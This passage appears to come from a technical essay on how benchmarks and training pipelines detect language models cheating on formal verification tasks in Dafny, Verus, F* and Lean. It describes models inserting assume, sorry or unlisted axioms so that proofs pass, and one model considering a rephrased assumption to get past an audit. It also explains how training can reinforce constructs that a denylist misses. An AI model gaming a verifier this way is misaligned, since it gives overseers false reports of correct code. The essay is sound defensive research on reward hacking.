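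The Lean list covers replacements for compiled code, which the axiom report doesn't show. But it omits `native_decide` and includes `constant`, a keyword that current versions of Lean have replaced with `opaque`.

### A language model as the judge

Models tested on AlgoVeri return the whole file, including the specification, which the prompt tells them not to change. Zhao and colleagues describe their evaluation without mentioning a text scan or an automatic comparison with the original file. If the verifier accepts a solution, a language model then judges whether it implements the requested algorithm.

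The judge catches cheating, such as a contradictory `assume` or a `sorry`, and also rejects honest solutions that use a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Bubble sort, for example, meets the same specification as merge sort, so it would pass the verifier even if the task asked for merge sort.

The table gives the number of problems solved out of 77, first according to the verifier alone and then after the judge's review:

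| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 rounds | 38, then 33 | 11, then 9 | 18, then 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 rounds | 43, then 31 | 20, then 19 | 7, then 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 runs of 15 rounds | 34, then 22 | 10, then 8 | 20, then 11 |

The judge rejected more than a quarter of Gemini's Dafny solutions and half of GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean solutions, but the results don't separate cheating from simpler algorithms. If the judge caught all the cheating, the number of honest proofs lies between the two figures in each cell. Scanning the source before the judge's review would narrow that range with almost no extra computation. The scan would also give the same verdict every time, which a language model might not.

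Some of AlgoVeri's Lean task files contain `sorry` outside the sections that models fill in, mostly in place of simple proofs that a function terminates. Scanning only the models' sections, as in the vericoding benchmark, would avoid flagging these. An axiom report would have the same problem as with BigNum, because it would list `sorryAx` for any theorem about a function whose termination proof is `sorry`.

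The matching specifications also make the languages easier to compare. All three models in the table did best in Dafny, so Dafny's lead in the vericoding benchmark isn't due only to easier tasks. The order of Verus and Lean is less clear. After the judge's review, Gemini 3 Flash did much better in Verus, GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine problems in each, and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better in Lean.

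## Why a list of forbidden constructs stays incomplete

AlgoVeri's lists are longer than the vericoding benchmark's and still omit some constructs. Some of these gaps are oversights, but even a careful designer would probably miss some constructs, because other people keep changing the language that the list has to match.

A benchmark's denylist check is sound for a given version of a verifier if no solution can use a trusted construct and pass. This requires the denylist's patterns to match every trusted construct in that version, in every spelling the version accepts.

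The benchmark's designers control D but not T(v), which is controlled by the verifier's developers. Suppose D matches all of T(v) when the benchmark comes out, and the verifier's next release adds a new spelling for an old attribute. Under the old version, a solution with the new spelling would have failed with a syntax error, so its absence from D did no harm. The new version accepts the spelling and nothing in D matches it, so the unedited benchmark now passes a solution it would have rejected before.

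In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write verified programs in Dafny and in Python, using the Nagini verifier. They describe their check for trusted constructs as an enumeration, "only as strong as the construct list for the proof language in use". Specification checks don't have this problem. Theirs tests whether each solution reproduces a known original specification.

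A benchmark can stop T(v) from growing by staying on one version of the verifier, as TLA-Verus does. But it then also keeps that version's bugs, and a bug can act like an undocumented trusted construct. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the Lean bug that helped DeepSeek-Prover V2 affected at least three of its claimed proofs, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. The bug involved `apply?`, an ordinary command that searches for a useful lemma, so no reasonable denylist would have included it. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0, but a benchmark that stayed on an older version to keep its list from going out of date would still be exposed to it.

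### Six causes of gaps

A list of forbidden words can miss a construct that has more than one spelling. Dafny's `{:axiom}`, for example, can now also be written `@Axiom`. In a language that lets programmers define their own syntax, the number of spellings has no limit. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a Lean checking service, describes a submission that assembled the keyword for declaring an axiom during compilation, so the word never appeared in the source. The service rejected the submission because the finished proof depended on an axiom outside the allowlist. A word list could catch such cases only by also banning the features that let programmers define syntax, which many legitimate Lean files use.

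New annotations can leave a list incomplete. Verus's `assume_specification`, for example, was missing from the guide's page on trusted components. Most new annotations are harmless, but someone has to check each one. Dafny's manual for version 4.4.0 doesn't list `{:inductionTrigger}` among the attributes for functions and methods. By July 2025, the manual listed it, along with `{:resource_limit}` as a second name for `{:rlimit}`. Neither attribute skips a proof, so a denylist didn't need to change, but its maintainer had to read about both to know that.

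**An option instead of a keyword.** F*'s `lax` switches off proofs for part of a file without putting `assume` or `admit` anywhere in it.

A source scan cannot find a Dafny lemma without a body by searching for a forbidden word, because the problem is an omission. The scan would have to parse the program to recognize where the body should have been.

**A trusted fact from another file.** In MiniF2F-Dafny, the faulty definition of `log` is in a shared file that the validator trusts. Dafny's defaults make such problems easy to overlook. According to its user guide, the verifier checks only the files named on the command line, not the files they include, and a failure in an included file can hide a failure in the file being checked. The option `--verify-included-files` makes Dafny check the included files too.

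VeruSAGE-Bench's checkers can't ban `external_body` outright because the benchmark's files legitimately need trusted functions. Ma and colleagues had the same problem with SWE-Proof, a set of Nagini tasks based on real changes to Python projects. Its reference programs declare an average of 0.5 axioms each, so the researchers reject only constructs that the model adds. For their DafnyBench tasks in which the model writes the code, they dropped seven programs that still contained a trusted construct after they removed the solution.

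If a checker exempts the author's constructs by recording only which kinds the original file contains, then one axiom by the author would let the model add any number of axioms. Counting the constructs is better, and comparing each one with the original is better still.

### Rejecting harmless text

D can also match text that isn't in T(v), such as a comment that mentions `assume`. Ma and colleagues remove comments and quoted strings before they search, which prevents most of these errors. However, if the script and the verifier differ on where a comment ends, the script may remove code that the verifier processes.

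A designer can also ban a construct that needs no trust at all, as VeruSyn does with `assert(false)`.

Someone whose correct proof is rejected will probably complain, so these errors come to light, but a missing check goes unnoticed, as the FStarDataSet paper points out. This is a good reason to make patterns broad, like the substring search for `assume` that also finds Verus's `assume_specification`.

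### Containing an assumption and depending on one

A source scan finds out whether a file contains a trusted construct, but a benchmark needs to know whether the result depends on one. These can differ, as in this Lean file:

```lean
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5

theorem honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

A scan for `axiom` rejects the file, even though the axiom report for `honest` is empty because Lean proves the theorem by calculation, without using `shortcut`. When a theorem cites an unproved lemma in another file, the scan accepts the theorem's file, and only the axiom report reveals the missing proof.

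*s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs about low-level code, uses a method that falls between these two. Its proof assistant, HOL Light, can list every axiom it has accepted so far. The evaluation script compares this list before and after running a solution and marks the result as "CHEATING" if it has changed. Because the script checks the accepted axioms, it doesn't matter how the solution spells anything. But the script would also reject a solution with an unused axiom, like `shortcut`.

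Dafny can also report some dependencies. Dafny (2023) introduced the option `--warn-redundant-assumptions`, which warns about any `assume` statement or precondition that no proof needed. If a solution contains an `assume` that draws no warning, some proof presumably used it. This test is weaker than Lean's, which follows a theorem's dependencies through every lemma it cites. With Dafny, a benchmark would have to trace those lemmas itself.

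### Five remedies

The remedies below run from weakest to strongest. The table shows how far each language supports them today:

| Remedy | Dafny | Verus | F* | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parsing, with unknown attributes rejected | Designers would have to build it | Partly, with Lynette | Designers would have to build it | Difficult, since files can define syntax |
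| Strict mode | `dafny audit` and warnings as errors | `--no-cheating` | An option that makes `assume` and `admit` errors | Warnings as errors, mainly for `sorry` |
| Dependency report with an allowlist | Partly, with the redundancy warnings | None known | None known | Yes |
| Independent replay | No | No | No | Yes |

**Longer lists** work in every language and take minutes to write. The designer has to trust that D matches all of T(v) and check this again for every release. Testing the list against known bad solutions can reveal gaps but can't prove there are none. A longer list also tends to reject more harmless code.

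Instead of searching for forbidden constructs, a checker can parse each solution and reject any syntax, including attributes, that isn't on an allowlist. This check is sound if the allowlist contains nothing in T(v), the set of trusted constructs in version v. A new release can add a trusted construct without breaking the check, because the new construct isn't on the allowlist. The check can become unsound if the allowlist includes a trusted construct by mistake, such as Dafny's `expect`, or if a release changes what an allowed construct means.

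The designer also has to trust that the parser interprets the program as the verifier does. A still needs upkeep, but neglecting it does less damage. If nobody adds `{:resource_limit}` to A, the checker rejects legitimate solutions that use it, and someone will notice. The parser can also find missing bodies. In Verus, Lynette already applies the principle to whole items, but not to what is inside a proof.

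Relying on the verifier's strict mode leaves the list to the language's developers, who know the language best. Benchmark designers must trust that the mode covers everything they care about and that a solution can't turn it off. The developers may have built the mode for another purpose. For example, `dafny audit` recommends `expect` instead of reporting it. To keep the check current, designers mostly need to reread the documentation when they upgrade the verifier.

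Dafny has had strict modes for a long time. According to an old manual page on linuxmanpag.es, the `/noCheating` option dealt with `assume` and also dropped "free" invariants, which were loop invariants that Dafny didn't check. A benchmark that used this option would have covered free invariants even if its designers didn't know about them.

MPI-SWS's *Add config option to deny `rr::trust_me` and `rr::only_spec`* proposes something similar for RefinedRust, another verifier for Rust. Its flag would confirm that every annotated proof has been done and that no specification is merely assumed. Judging by the title, the flag would work by denying two named annotations, so it would be a denylist too. If RefinedRust gained a third annotation of this kind, someone would have to add it to the list, which is more likely to happen when the same team maintains both the language and the list.

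**Dependency reports with an allowlist** don't depend on how a construct is spelled. Designers have to trust the code that produces the report, and they still have to compare the theorem statement with the original separately. The allowlist needs upkeep only when the permitted axioms change, which is rare for Lean's three standard axioms. Benchmarks that permit native computation need more upkeep, as the change in Lean 4.29.0 showed.

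*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes tools for Lean and for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and combines a word ban with a check of the theorem's assumptions. Its checker first rejects axioms, unfinished proofs and extra imports, which could hide redefinitions. It then recompiles the file in a clean directory and compares Rocq's report of the theorem's assumptions with a list of standard-library axioms. The word ban takes little computation and finds the common cases early, and the report exposes those it misses.

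An axiom allowlist alone can still be insufficient for verified programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 Lean projects in which an agent writes code and proofs across several files. The grader copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the project and applies an axiom allowlist. A rule-based detector and a language model then look for declarations that make proofs trivial or let the program that runs differ from the one in the proof. Lean's `implemented_by` can introduce such a difference without adding an axiom. T(v) is therefore larger for a benchmark that evaluates the compiled program than for one that evaluates only theorems, and the additional constructs still need a list.

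GNATprove, the verifier for SPARK, reports assumptions in a form meant for human reviewers. According to AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, the `--assumptions` switch records the assumptions about called procedures that a proof depends on, for example that an unanalyzed procedure meets its postcondition. The record also covers partially verified procedures, but it is incomplete because it omits assumptions about the code that calls a procedure.

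AdaCore supplements the switch with a long list of named assumptions that people have to review by hand. One item covers every `pragma Assume` and every annotation that dismisses an unproved check. Programmers give a written reason for each, for example that a device never runs long enough for its clock counter to overflow. An automated benchmark can't judge those reasons. But after scanning separately for the two kinds of annotation, it could compare the records for the task and the solution and reject any new assumption.

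**Independent replay** checks the finished proof again with software that the solution couldn't have influenced. The allowlist is still needed, because the kernel also accepts declared axioms on replay. Replay makes the rest of the check more trustworthy by confirming that the kernel accepts the proof whose axioms the report lists. For Lean, Comparator combines replay with an allowlist. Designers who use it still have to trust the kernel and the challenge file, and keep their tool versions matched.

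Dafny, Verus and F* rely on the solver's result, so an independent checker has nothing to replay, and a benchmark can only run the verifier again. GNATprove has a `--replay` option that rechecks stored proof results, which is useful for confirming someone else's report. But any `pragma Assume` is still in the source, so the recheck relies on it too.

Running the verifier again still helps if the agent can't interfere. Strelbytska and colleagues prevent interference for Verus by giving separate Linux accounts to the agent that writes proofs, the agent that reviews them and the program that controls the repository. The proof-writing agent can request a check or a merge but can't approve its own work or alter the signed record of results. This stops the agent from bypassing the check, but the check still relies on a list of constructs.

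### The case for denylists

Denylists are useful despite their gaps, and Verus's developers recommend one. Verus's guide warns that language models sometimes cheat to make proofs pass, which "happens a lot when the proof task is difficult". It suggests searching the model's additions for `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and `axiom`. Precisely detecting changes to specifications or executable code takes a parser, according to the guide, but a simple search easily finds these four constructs.

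A search like this takes a fraction of a second, so a model can use it after every draft. The Verus guide's sample prompt includes an instruction to run the checker before finishing. Ma and colleagues also let their model request an audit at any time, and the reply identifies the offending clause, which makes it easy to act on. Lean's axiom report, by comparison, lists an axiom but doesn't show which proof step introduced it.

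A short list also suits the way models usually break the rules. Models tested on VERINA wrote `sorry` when they couldn't finish a proof, and the models in Patel's comparison used `native_decide` when nobody had told them not to. A model that takes the most familiar shortcut will mostly use the constructs that designers think of first. A list of the common constructs may be enough for a person checking an assistant's work, or for a benchmark that gives a model one attempt without feedback.

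This defense assumes that the model picks its shortcuts without regard to the list. It gets weaker when the model receives repeated feedback, because a message naming the forbidden word also shows the model which word to avoid. In one episode that Ma and colleagues reproduce, the model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy and added an assumption, which the audit rejected. On its next turn, it considered whether a differently phrased assumption would pass.

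### Training against the check

A gap matters most when developers train a model on the checker's verdict, because training can reinforce whatever gets through. Ma and colleagues' scoring rule shows how much can depend on one missing entry. If the specification is intact, a solution's score is

s = Ω − 3 × [trusted construct found] + 2 × [verified with no trusted construct found]

Ω is the weighted share of proof obligations that the solution meets, from 0 to 1, and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An honest but incomplete proof scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the model uses a construct that assumes the hard step, and the verifier then reports every obligation as proved, so Ω = 1. If the construct is on the list, the score is 1 − 3 = −2, which is lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. If it isn't on the list, the score is 1 + 2 = 3, the same as for a complete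 proof.

Their largest model makes eight attempts at each task, and training reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. If seven attempts are honest failures with equal scores and the eighth uses an unlisted construct, the eighth scores about two and a half standard deviations above the average, so training makes that behavior more likely. If the construct had been listed, the attempt would have scored about as far below the average, and training would have discouraged it.

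Ma and colleagues report that audit failures started at 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench, depending on the model, and fell to nearly zero for the largest one. They attribute the early failures to models rewriting the specification, so these figures provide little information about trusted constructs. They explain the decline by saying that models stop trying these shortcuts once the shortcuts no longer help. That is plausible, but audit failures would also have fallen if a model had switched to a construct missing from the list.

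Some of the researchers' other evidence doesn't depend on the list. When the model also had to fix the Python project itself, the share of fixes that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5% during training. The model evidently did improve, although the tests check only the fix, not the proof. The researchers also kept the text of every submission, so they could search it again with a longer list.

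*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models learn to exploit lenient checkers, though it studies decisions under written policies rather than program proofs. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each of several weakened versions of an exact checker. The exact checker also scored every answer, but those scores didn't affect the training. With one kind of weakness, the model was less accurate on the exact checker than a model trained on exact scores in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. Training against another lenient checker gave even worse results.

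Developers of verified-code models sometimes penalize known shortcuts. In a later training run, Tan gave a score of −0.5 to any Dafny program that changed the specification or bypassed verification, and 0.1 to a program that did neither and compiled but didn't verify. This penalty discourages the shortcuts that the detector recognizes, but the model can still earn up to 1, the full reward for a verified program, with a shortcut that the detector misses.

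A developer can look for this problem with a stronger check that is not used in training. In Lean, a quick word search could supply the reward while Comparator rechecks a sample of the accepted proofs. If the share that Comparator rejects rises during training, the model is probably learning to exploit the search. Dafny, Verus and F* have no equally strong check, so developers would have to read a sample of the accepted solutions, scan them with a longer list, or run the programs on tests.
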